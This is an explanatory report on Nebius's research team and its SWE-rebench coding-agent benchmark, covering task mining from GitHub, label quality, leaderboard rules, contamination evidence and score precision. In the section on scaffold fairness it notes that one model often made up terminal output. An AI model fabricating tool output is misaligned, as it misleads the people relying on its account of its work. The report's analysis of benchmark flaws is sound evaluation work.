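# Nebius's AI research team: SWE-rebench and open research on coding agents

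## Who does this research, and why does a cloud company publish it?

SWE-rebench is a public collection of programming tasks from real software projects. Researchers use it to train and compare AI models that repair code. It was made by a research team at Nebius, an Amsterdam company that mainly rents out computers to people who build AI. The team has also published methods for training such models, tens of thousands of recordings of models attempting tasks, and some of the software that runs the models. All of this is free to download, which is a little surprising for a company that makes its money from other work.

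Until 2024, Nebius Group N.V. was called Yandex N.V. and was the Dutch parent of Yandex, the Russian search company. It completed the sale of its Russian businesses in July 2024, according to its annual report for that year. Those businesses had made up more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and staff. The group kept a young cloud business and a few smaller ventures such as Avride, which develops self-driving cars. Its revenue was $117.5 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $981 million, 571% more than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). All but about $7 million of that came from the AI cloud, by the figures in Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). This growth is expensive. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) put the quarter's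 net loss at $37.5 million and planned capital spending for 2026 at $27 billion.

### One bug and its vocabulary

Suppose a small open-source library splits restaurant bills. When it divides 10.00 among three people, it returns 3.33 for each, which loses a cent. A user reports the bug by filing an *issue* on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A maintainer corrects the rounding and submits the fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before the project accepts it. The changed lines form a *patch*. A careful maintainer also adds an automated test that calls the function and checks that the shares add up to 10.00. This is called a *fail-to-pass test* because it fails on the old code and passes on the new.

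The issue serves as the problem and the test checks the answer, so nobody has to write a question specially. The academic benchmark SWE-bench introduced this way of grading in 2023, and the Nebius team builds on it, as Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* explains.

The system being tested is a *coding agent*, a language model with a copy of the project and tools such as a command line. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. On the bill splitter, an agent might first call the function to reproduce the missing cent, then search for the line that does the rounding, edit it, and run the project's existing tests. The full record of the agent's actions and the responses to them is called a *trajectory*.

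After the agent finishes, the grading program saves its patch and builds a separate, fresh copy of the project as it stood before the maintainer's fix. It adds the maintainer's tests, applies the agent's patch, and runs the tests. The agent has no access to the new tests while it works. Grading is cheap because no person has to read the agent's code, but the tests can reject a correct repair. If the maintainer's test required the *first* diner to pay 3.34, an agent that charged the extra cent to the last diner would fail even though its repair was good.

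The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and passes results back. A better scaffold can raise a model's score with no change to the model. In *SWE-rebench*, the post that launched the team's leaderboard, Golubev gives this as a reason for running models in one fixed scaffold.

The same post also addresses *contamination*. The fix for the bill splitter is public on GitHub from the day the maintainer submits it. A model trained on a later copy of the site may have seen the fix, so a high score could reflect memory. This problem gets worse as a fixed benchmark ages. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people, in August 2024, and it was the standard comparison for a long time. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), on the grounds that the tests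 had flaws and that answers had leaked into training data. SWE-rebench deals with leakage by regularly adding new tasks and comparing their dates with the models' release dates.

Scores also need care, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Say it repairs the bill splitter in two attempts out of five. *Pass@1*, or the *resolved rate*, is the average success rate of a single attempt, so this task contributes 0.4. *Pass@5* counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works, so the task contributes 1. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.4 and k = 5, this is about 0.92. The increase from 0.4 to 0.92 helps in practice only if you can tell which of the five patches is good, and part of the team's research is about how to identify it.

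This research needs a lot of computers, partly because the Nebius researchers usually run an agent at least five times on each task. A single experiment on SWE-bench Verified therefore produces 2,500 or more patches to grade, each in its own software environment.

### The team and its releases

On its research page, Nebius describes the AI R&D team's purpose as "application-oriented AI research" and promises to share the resulting data, models and code. Nebius's *In-house LLM R&D* names Boris Yangel, a research engineer who had earlier worked on self-driving cars and AI assistants, as the team's leader. Ibragim Badertdinov and Alexander Golubev, both lead machine-learning engineers, are repeatedly credited on the coding-agent work. Badertdinov is first author of both SWE-rebench papers. Yangel is last author of the 2025 paper but is not one of the four people credited on the 2026 paper.

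The group appears to be small. The 2025 paper has nine authors, and another paper from that year, on search methods, has twelve, many of them the same people. Nebius as a whole had 1,371 employees in March 2025.

Work on coding agents began in mid-2024, and these are the main releases since:

- 2024: SWE-bench-extra, a dataset of about 6,400 tasks, and with it some 80,000 trajectories of agents attempting them.
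- By mid-2025: Kvax, a library for training language models on long texts. On 1 May 2025, by the date in Plushcap, an index of company blogs, the team also posted a study of models that judge an agent's attempts.
- 2025: the SWE-rebench leaderboard. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, described the method behind it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.
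- 2025: more than 21,000 tasks for training, which Badertdinov, in *SWE-rebench dataset*, announced after the leaderboard had opened. By late September the team had also released code for grading patches on many machines at once.
- After that dataset: 67,074 further trajectories, from 1,823 Python projects, and models trained on them at two sizes, in Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*.
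- February 2026: SWE-rebench V2, the subject of a paper by Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*. It has more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, and Badertdinov, in *Meet SWE-rebench-V2*, counts over 100,000 additional tasks that come from pull requests.

Unlike the other projects, Kvax has nothing to do with repairing code. When a language model processes a text, an operation called attention relates each word or word fragment to others in the text, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. FlashAttention is a well-known way to compute this without holding the whole table of pairs in memory. Kvax implements it for JAX, a numerical computing framework from Google. For training, it adds support for *document masks*, which let engineers pack several short documents into one long sequence while keeping the model from relating words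 across the boundaries, and *context parallelism*, which divides one long sequence among several processors. Nebius reports that Kvax outperforms many other implementations on long, densely packed sequences. A company that trains models on its own machines would want such a tool even if no one else used it.

Later in 2026 it becomes harder to tell which work belongs to this team. By June the company's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed two papers on speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it, but the page does not credit them to a particular group. A July post on a recipe for DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, carries the name of Hooman Ramezani, who is not an author of either SWE-rebench paper. The company has also been acquiring research staff. Nebius (2026) announced in May that the core engineering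 and research team of the AI firm Clarifai, led by its founder Matthew Zeiler, was joining to strengthen a product called Token Factory.

### Ties to the business

The AI R&D team works closely with Token Factory, the part of Nebius that runs AI models for customers so they don't have to manage any machines. On a page about its research infrastructure, Nebius describes turning the team's results into services for fine-tuning models and into faster inference, which means running a trained model. Some of the team's internal systems have also become products. Nebius gives the example of ConTree, which provides isolated environments where agents can run code.

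The tie to TractoAI is the best documented. TractoAI is a cloud platform for processing very large amounts of data. The company says on its About page that it launched in 2023, runs on Nebius hardware and is "backed by Nebius", which could mean ownership or only investment. The platform builds on YTsaurus, a storage and processing system that began inside Yandex. The SWE-rebench researchers used TractoAI to collect tasks, build a software environment for each, grade the patches and store the results. They ran the agents on Kubernetes, an open-source system for spreading programs over many machines. They had up to 8,000 agent environments running at once, partly on underused CPUs in machines bought for their GPUs.

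Nebius's researchers needed three attempts to get the grading to work, which gives some idea of what a cloud company can learn from in-house users, since an outside customer with the same trouble might have gone to a competitor. They began with Kubernetes, but each task needs a different environment, and the job descriptions grew too large for the system to store. One big grading job could also occupy the entire cluster and hold up everybody else. They moved to TractoAI, which shared the machines fairly, but the type of job they chose could hold no more than 100 tasks, so they still had to split the dataset by hand. They then switched to another type of TractoAI job, which let the platform do the splitting.

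Nebius says it formed the team for this kind of learning. The company wanted to sell a platform for all machine-learning work, and concluded that it had to train large models itself: "What else would enable us to practically understand ML engineers' needs?" The industry calls this dogfooding, using your own product before you sell it. The team is also the first to try the company's new hardware, including new types of machine for training, according to a passage in an investor's LunarCrush post that is attributed to a Nebius blog.

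Nebius could test its cloud in private, so dogfooding explains why it would do research but not why it would publish the results. Its stated reasons for publishing are "democratizing progress" and fostering "broader progress in the field". It also runs a programme that gives academic researchers credits to spend on its cloud or on Token Factory. There is no particular reason to doubt the sincerity of any of this, but the posts also promote commercial products. The launch posts for SWE-rebench and V2 both end with links to Nebius AI Cloud and Token Factory. The V2 post's further reading includes an announcement that anyone with a credit card can rent Nvidia's Blackwell processors from Nebius. The grading code that the team released in 2025 can use TractoAI as its engine, and the accompanying post reports that a full run of SWE-bench Verified took about 18 minutes on TractoAI's self-service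 cluster.

Beyond that, we can only infer why Nebius publishes this research. The most plausible commercial motive relates to what the company is giving away.

Anyone who trains an agent on the 32,000 free tasks has to run it through them many times, so releasing the tasks raises demand for the computing power Nebius sells. The tasks' likely users also resemble Nebius's customers. Most of its cloud revenue in 2024 came from AI startups, and in July 2026 ServerNews' *Стартап Reflection AI приобретёт вычислительные мощности Nebius на $1 млрд* (2026) reported that one such startup, Reflection AI, had agreed to buy $1 billion of computing power in a deal running to 2029. No public source links that purchase, or any other, to the research.

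Reputation is another likely motive. Nebius competes with many companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips, and its annual report describes plans to offer more than bare machines. Cerebral Valley's *nebius is climbing the stack from compute to inference and agentic platforms*, which introduces an interview with chief technology officer Danila Shtan, calls this a bet that software will decide which company wins. A benchmark that engineers consult when choosing a model is good publicity for that plan. Badertdinov (2026) opened *SWE-rebench*, a talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference, with that choice. The investor on LunarCrush cites the in-house team as one reason to prefer Nebius to its rivals, but one enthusiastic shareholder's opinion is weak evidence. Published papers probably help with hiring too. The annual report stresses the company's dependence on skilled engineers, but it does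 not link recruitment to open research.

Nebius has not published the team's budget or an estimate of its effect on sales, so the value of this work to the company is unknown. The nearest figure is the $129.7 million that the group spent on product development in 2024, mostly on staff, which covered every business it then owned, including self-driving cars.

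## How does SWE-rebench turn GitHub history into tasks?

GitHub holds millions of pull requests, but most of them lack the issue or the test that made the bill-splitter bug usable as a task. Even a pull request with both can't be used until the old version of the project installs and runs. SWE-bench relied on manual setup, which limited it to a small number of well-known projects. The Nebius team set out to automate this step, first with SWE-bench-extra in 2024 and then with the larger pipeline that Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues described in a 2025 paper.

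### The 2025 pipeline

The team drew on GitHub Archive, a public daily record of events on GitHub, and on full copies of the projects' histories. It collected about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. These came from more than 30,000 repositories (each a project's files and their history), all mainly in Python and under licences that allow wide reuse. Simple rules cut the pull requests to about 153,400 candidates. The maintainers must have accepted the pull request and closed the issue. The pull request must resolve only one issue and change 1 to 15 files, including both tests and other code. A program then turns the changes to test files into the hidden tests and the other changes into the reference fix.

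Other people may change the project while a maintainer is still preparing a fix. Comparing the project before and after the fix would then include their changes too, and the tests might check features that the issue never mentioned. The Nebius pipeline therefore uses only the commits on the maintainer's own branch, when those commits still exist.

The next step is to install each project. An old Python project may need a particular version of Python, some system libraries, and older releases of some packages. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, searches the project's file list for files likely to contain installation instructions, then writes a recipe that gives the Python version, the packages and the command that runs the tests. It writes up to three recipes per task, and if one fails, it reads the error log and tries to correct the recipe. Tasks from the same version of a project share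 a recipe. The method found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The other 69% dropped out for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their potential tasks, so the dataset presumably leans towards projects that are easy to install.

The program then adds the maintainer's tests and runs them first without the fix and then with it. At least one test must fail without the fix, every test that failed must pass with it, and every test that passed must still pass. On the bill splitter, the test that divides 10.00 among three would have to fail first and then pass, while a test that divides 9.00 would have to pass both times. The team also records the exact version of every installed package so others can rebuild the environment.

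This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

### How good are the quality labels?

Even after these checks, the tests may reject a correct repair, as with the diner's extra cent, and the issue may be too vague to work from. People can review tasks for these problems, but this is slow and costs money. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a Zhejiang University paper on automating this review, puts the cost of human checking at about $100 a task. At that rate, checking SWE-rebench would have cost more than $2 million.

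The team instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the judgements that human engineers had made for SWE-bench Verified. The resulting model labels each task for complexity, clarity of the issue and correctness of the tests. Golubev and his co-authors tried it on 413 examples that it had not seen in training:

| Label | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Share of the rarer class found |
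|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | 81% | 76% | 71% of tasks that take over an hour |
| Issue clarity | 79% | 80% | 20% of unclear issues |
| Test correctness | 67% | 56% | 42% of flawed tests |

The accuracy figures make the model look better than it is. Because 329 of the 413 issues were clear, a program that always answered "clear" would be slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned model. The model found only a fifth of the unclear issues, and fewer than half of the issues it flagged were actually unclear. It did better on tests but still missed most of the flawed ones. If SWE-rebench resembles the validation examples, keeping only the tasks with a good test label would reduce the share of flawed tests from 44% to about 34%. It may not resemble them, since the validation examples come from a narrower set of projects.

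So the complexity label is useful for choosing easier or harder tasks, while the other two are weak filters. The pipeline keeps tasks with bad labels, attaches the labels, and leaves the filtering to users. In the paper's sample task, the issue begins "The new syntax doesn't work", and the model gave its text a 3, the vaguest grade on the scale that the human engineers used. The hidden test checks that an internal value called "life" equals 1. An agent that trains on a task like this may be penalised for a sensible repair.

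### What V2 changed

SWE-rebench V2, which Badertdinov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers languages beyond Python. Each language has its own tools for installing and testing software, so a fixed sequence of steps fails more often. V2 instead uses an interactive agent that works at a command line inside a *container*, an isolated environment that holds the project and the software it needs. The agent tries to install the project, reads the errors and tries again until the tests run, then records the commands that worked. It does this once per repository, and the program reuses the commands for the repository's other tasks.

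The team compared the fixed sequence with the agent on 103 tasks, each from a different repository, covering ten languages. People had already worked out a correct setup for each task, and an attempt succeeded only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as that setup. With the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the fixed sequence succeeded 12.1% of the time and the agent up to 27.1%. Allowing ten attempts raised the fixed sequence's success rate to only 15.7%, but the agent's to 62.7%. An agent running on a 30-billion-parameter model also beat the fixed sequence running on the 480-billion-parameter one.

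In 2025 the interactive agent's advantage had looked much smaller. On 18 Python tasks, the agent set up eight in one run, and the fixed method also set up eight with three recipes. The team chose the fixed method at the time because it was cheaper.

V2 has two further checks. Three language models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) read each issue, and any one of them can reject it as too vague. The program also runs each task's tests three times and drops the task if the results change, since some tests depend on timing or chance.

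| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| After repository filters | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Installed, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Accepted by the three judges | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one in 920 pull requests becomes a task. The first big losses come from how people use GitHub, since seven in ten pull requests have no tests and nine in ten of the rest have no linked issue. Setup and testing then remove 93% of what remains. The team allowed the agent only one attempt per repository, and it succeeded on about 20% of them. More attempts would probably yield many more tasks from the same history.

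The setup agent made about 535,000 calls to its model, which cost about $1,900 at commercial prices, or roughly 9 cents per repository. That figure covers only the setup agent's use of the model. The team also ran 583,809 container builds, which took about 26,400 job-hours, or three years if run one at a time on one machine. The finished containers occupy 26 TiB of storage.

For comparison, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *daVinci-Env* that they spent $891,000, or about $20 per environment, to build OpenSWE, a rival collection of 45,320 Python environments. Their agents wrote a separate environment and test script for every task, whereas V2 needs only one setup per repository, so the two costs cover different amounts of work.

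### How many vague issues get past the judges?

Badertdinov and colleagues tested their clarity filter on 1,699 SWE-bench issues, each graded by three people. An issue counted as underspecified if at least one grader judged it so. The prompt that V2 uses had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.10, but the paper does not specify whether these figures are for the clear issues or the underspecified ones. With that recall, the filter either rejects nine in ten clear issues or accepts nine in ten underspecified ones.

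The reported accuracy of 0.65 implies that the unnamed class is the vague issues, and that the filter catches one in ten of them. If π is the class's share of all issues, the filter misses 90% of the class, for an error rate of 0.90π. At a precision of 0.83, false alarms add 0.10π × 0.17/0.83, or about 0.02π. The total error rate is 0.35, so π is about 0.38. This matches the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, where all three graders called about 1,050 of the 1,699 issues clear and at least one grader found the remaining 38% vague.

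The team chose this prompt for its precision. It rarely discards a good task, but it also removes few vague ones. It would reject about 78 of the 1,699 issues, and 36% of the remaining 1,620 or so would still be vague, compared with 38% before filtering.

V2's three judges should catch more than this, since any one of them can reject an issue, but how much more is unclear. In the real run, they removed a fifth of the tasks. The paper's experiment with three judges seems instead to have rejected an issue only when all three agreed, and recall fell to 0.06. With a plainer version of the prompt, the three models separately caught 24%, 18% and 10% of the vague issues. Even with no overlap, they would together have caught only about half. The human standard is strict, and an agent may manage an issue that one grader in three found vague, but V2 probably still contains a good number of unclear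 tasks.

### Do the tasks work?

To test the tasks, the team ran seven models on 300 of them, 60 each in Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and Scala. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass@1, at 25.2%, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, at 8.8%. Scores this low could mean that the tasks are hard or that they are broken.

The team read the failures and found some of both. In some cases, the tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue. Suppose the maintainer of the bill splitter had put the fix in a new function and written the test to call it. An agent that corrected the old function would fail even if its arithmetic was right. In other cases, the issue linked to essential information instead of stating it. V2 therefore labels each task as clean or as having one of seven kinds of flaw. It also lists the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call, which users can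 add to the issue as a hint.

All five models in this comparison did better on tasks labeled clean than on tasks labeled flawed, in a sample where both groups had a similar mix of languages and sizes. Opus 4.5, for example, had a pass@1 of 22% on the clean tasks and 6% on the flawed ones. No model solved more than 34% of the clean tasks, even with three attempts.

Later work by the same team suggests that the tests cause much of the problem. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) used V2's method to build 364 new tasks, all labelled "clean", in 13 less common languages such as Haskell and Swift. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then inspected the tasks and found faults in 328. In 300, the tests checked for names or exact outputs that the issue did not give. In 323, they left part of the required behaviour unchecked, so a wrong fix might pass.

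The figure of 90% is probably too high. The team also compared a panel of three judges, including Luna, with two engineers on 65 tasks. The panel caught 49 of the 51 tasks that the engineers considered flawed, but it also rejected 7 of the 14 sound ones. Before discussing their verdicts, the engineers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict.

A second experiment in *Longtail-SWE* provides stronger evidence, using 63 tasks whose descriptions stayed the same while agents repaired the tests. Dobrovolskii and colleagues graded the same patches from Claude Opus 5.5 with the old tests and then with the new ones, and the success rate rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. If the repaired tests are right, the old ones had rejected more than half of the good patches. The share of good patches rejected may be lower among V2's clean tasks, because *Longtail-SWE* also rescues candidates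 that V2's labels mark as flawed. Neither experiment examined the 32,079 released tasks. But the method is the same, and there is no obvious reason it would work much better on Python or Go.

V2's additional collection of tasks from pull requests carries a different risk, because its problem descriptions may reveal the solution. These tasks have no linked issue, so a language model wrote each description from the pull request's text and its patch. To test the method, the team generated 509 such descriptions for pull requests in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, which already has reference descriptions to compare them with. A model acting as judge found details of the solution in 117 of them (23%) and the outright solution in 12. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore describe the collection as a "lower-confidence" resource. The rate in the released tasks could differ, since none of the 509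 descriptions came from those tasks.

The V2 paper includes no training run, so it does not show that training on the data improves agents. The team says a convincing run across many languages would need substantial extra infrastructure. It also has not directly compared training on filtered and unfiltered tasks, which it leaves for future work.

### Who else has used the data?

Other groups have trained on the older, Python-only datasets. Golubev and his co-authors say that SWE-Dev, a 2025 project by Haoran Wang and colleagues, used SWE-bench-extra. Two papers from 2026 used SWE-rebench.

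Fu and colleagues used it as the standard of comparison for OpenSWE. They had the model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times, kept the successful trajectories from tasks that it solved once or twice, and trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate them. These are the resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the range across two scaffolds:

| Training data | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
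|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2–51.4% | 62.4–63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 59.8–62.4% | 65.0–66.0% |
| Both | 60.3–61.4% | 65.5–68.0% |

OpenSWE beat SWE-rebench in every direct comparison, by a wide margin on the smaller model. But OpenSWE had more than twice as many tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of individual tasks, and its makers were evaluating their own dataset. The best score in the study came from combining the two datasets, which suggests that SWE-rebench has something OpenSWE lacks, at least for the larger model.

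Fu and colleagues dropped about 2,500 of the 21,300 tasks, or 12%, because some environments could not run the real fix on their machines. The cause might be their own infrastructure. Packages or online resources might also have changed or disappeared, which the V2 paper warns can happen even when a project comes in a ready-made container.

The Zhejiang group, which was more interested in the flawed tasks, built EXLABEL, a labelling tool that learns from past human judgements, and used it to filter 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks. The group then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on successful trajectories from the remaining tasks. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the model resolved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 21.7% better than the same model trained on the unfiltered data. The paper's introduction does not specify whether that is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, so the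 unfiltered score could be about 54% or 44.5%. Either way, the flawed tasks had greatly reduced the model's performance, and EXLABEL recovered much of that loss by filtering the tasks better than Nebius had.

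## How are models ranked, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The SWE-rebench leaderboard uses tasks mined the same way as the training data, but far fewer of them, usually about 50 a month. Nebius runs every model on these tasks itself. On SWE-bench, developers mostly ran their own models and reported their own scores, so a high score might be due as much to an elaborate scaffold or several tries per task as to the model.

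### The rules, and how they have changed

Under the original protocol, which Golubev and his co-authors describe, every model worked in the same simple scaffold, with the same prompt and a context of 128,000 tokens. The context is the amount of text, counted in words and word fragments, that a model can take into account at once. The prompt, which is printed in full on the SWE-rebench site, barred the model from asking questions or editing existing tests. It included a worked example, the repair of a script that listed 4, 6 and 8 as prime numbers.

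Each model attempted every task five times. The site reports the resolved rate, pass@5 and the variation between runs. It shows a result in red if any of the tasks is older than the model.

The team has changed the rules several times. These are the main changes in the leaderboard's own notes, SWE-rebench (2026):

- June 2025: models could call the terminal as a built-in tool instead of writing commands as plain text.
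- September 2025: the table gained columns for cost and tokens. The team also turned on caching for Anthropic's models, which lets a provider reuse text it has already processed. The average cost of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from $5.29 to $0.91 a task.
- December 2025: OpenAI's models began to keep their earlier reasoning from one step to the next. The team also added Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, as a reference.
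- February to April 2026: three more commercial agents followed, namely OpenAI's Codex, Junie and Cursor. These run in their own scaffolds.
- From the February 2026 tasks on: the team removed the worked example and a limit of 80 steps per attempt. For some tasks, it now gives the model the names and inputs of the functions that the hidden tests call.

The step limit probably lowered most models' scores slightly. When the team doubled it for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in September 2025, the resolved rate rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%.

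### The standings in early May 2026

The newest full table from the leaderboard itself covers 57 tasks from 46 projects, all from February 2026. It has 34 entries, including these:

| Rank | Model or agent | Resolved rate | Run-to-run error | Pass@5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 0.66 | 70.2% | $1.12 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% | 1.85 | 73.7% | $0.62 |
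| 3 | GLM-5 | 62.8% | 0.86 | 70.2% | $0.76 |
| 4 | Junie | 62.8% | 1.02 | 68.4% | $1.14 |
| 5 | GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 62.8% | 1.79 | 70.2% | $0.63 |
| 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3% | 0.76 | 75.4% | $0.66 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 1.45 | 73.7% | $0.75 |
| 17 | Claude Code | 58.4% | 1.15 | 68.4% | $4.91 |
| 18 | Codex | 58.3% | 0.75 | 64.9% | $0.61 |
| 34 | gpt-oss-120b | 33.3% | 1.13 | 47.4% | $0.19 |

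The ranking depends on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be first by pass@5. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 tasks at least once, two more than Opus 4.6, but it solved only 24 in all five runs, compared with 34 for Opus. At least one result in the table also carries the contamination risk. GPT-5.4 has the date 5 March 2026 in its name, so every February task is older than the model.

Later results are available only second-hand. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports an update with 110 new Python tasks from March to May 2026, and a move from small monthly sets to larger batches. The WinCentral, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 58.9% of recent tasks at medium effort and 62.7% at its highest setting, which cost more than twice as much. Developers have since released several new generations of models.

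### Do the fresh tasks reveal contamination?

Golubev and his co-authors argue that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. They compared seven open-weight models on that benchmark and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
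| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost almost half its score on the fresh tasks, but every other model's score fell too. Harder tasks could explain these drops. The fresh tasks probably were harder, because people had screened the Verified tasks for solvability, while the SWE-rebench site warns that some of its own may be unsolvable.

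DeepSeek's March version (0324) beat its December version (1226) by 4.5 points on Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the fresh tasks. Harder tasks alone don't easily explain why the lead disappeared. Leakage could explain it, and so could training on problems similar to those in Verified, which come from only 12 projects, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes. The change could also be due to chance, since the pass@5 percentages imply only about 105 fresh tasks, and the March version led by 2.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025.

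Those January results allow a better test for leakage, because the source of the tasks stays the same and only the date changes. The team ran 13 models on both sets, counting Qwen3 models with and without "thinking" separately. Nine of them came out after 1 March 2025 and could have trained on the January fixes. The other four came out in 2024, so both sets were new to them. If leakage had inflated the January scores, the nine newer models should have done worse on the later tasks, relative to the older four.

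The four older models gained 1.9 points on average, while the nine newer ones stayed level. Part of this small difference comes from GPT-4.1, which fell by 4.4 points, though Llama-4-Maverick, also a newer model, rose by 3.7. Some of the nine may not have been trained on the January fixes, because training data collection ends some time before a model's release. The difference is weak evidence for contamination, and it doesn't show how much of the drop from Verified came from leakage.

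One could separate the two causes by testing models with different, known training cut-off dates on tasks from before and after each date. Harder tasks would lower every model's score in the same month, while leakage would make each model's score drop after its own cut-off. One could also alter old tasks so that the memorised fix no longer works.

Other evidence suggests that leakage is a real problem, whatever its share in these seven drops. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks, where models did better by 32% to 62.5% on the examples that most resembled their training data. Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified as possibly memorised.

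### OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, it named leakage and two kinds of faulty test as problems. Ganhotra summarises the faulty tests as either too narrow, rejecting correct patches over an unstated detail, or too wide, checking for behaviour that isn't in the task description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

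Scores on SWE-bench Verified have almost reached the maximum. The highest in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on 1 September, is 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs new models on the benchmark. If more than a few of the 500 tasks require details that the issue leaves out, a model could score 97% only through lucky guesses or some memory of the answers.

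### How precise is a score from 57 tasks?

Suppose Nebius had happened to collect 57 other tasks in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored a little higher or lower than 65%, and the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives the typical size of the difference:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 57) ≈ 0.063

The standard error is about 6 percentage points. A 95% range extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 53% to 78%. A 3-point lead on 57 tasks is a difference of about 1.7 tasks (0.03 × 57).

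The leaderboard's error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 measures only how much the score varies when the model repeats the *same* tasks. Opus solved 34 of the 57 tasks in every run and 17 in none, so only the other six could change its score between runs. More runs would reduce this error further, but they would hardly reduce the 6 points of error that come from the choice of tasks.

The 6-point standard error of a single score can overstate the uncertainty when comparing two models. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and part of that effect cancels out in the difference between them. If each score has a standard error s, and the correlation between the two models' results across tasks is ρ, the standard error of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s at 6 points and no correlation, this is 8.5 points. The leaderboard doesn't publish a correlation,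 but with an illustrative value of 0.8, the standard error falls to 3.8 points. A lead would then need to be about 7 points to pass the usual 95% test. In February, the gap between first and tenth place was smaller than that, at 5.3 points.

Such a lead can disappear within a month, as it did between two Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the January 2026 tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%, and the notes describe K2 Thinking as substantially better. In February, K2.5 was ahead by 1.1 points.

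Some commentators read far more into the rankings. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* noted that the top six models spanned 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six on SWE-rebench, and suggested that the difference showed how some of them got their scores. With 57 tasks, a spread of nearly six points could easily be due to chance. The article also called the problems "unpublished", although they come from public GitHub pages, and misread the dates 01/02 and 01/03 as 2 January and 1 March.

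Larger batches help. With 110 tasks, the standard error of a 65% score falls from 6.3 points to 4.5.

### Is the comparison fair?

Using the same scaffold for every model may favor some models over others. In 2025, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved about 3% of the tasks, and the team found that it often made up terminal output or got stuck in formatting errors. Its score therefore partly measures how well it follows the scaffold's format. The team acknowledges that tuning the scaffold to a model could raise that model's score, but says it wants a common baseline.

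Results from the commercial agents give some support to this choice. On the February tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% in Nebius's scaffold and 58.4% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 scored 62.8% in Nebius's scaffold and 58.3% in Codex. Vals AI found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex. The commercial products sometimes stop to ask the user a question, which goes unanswered in an automated test, so their lower scores don't mean they are worse for ordinary use.

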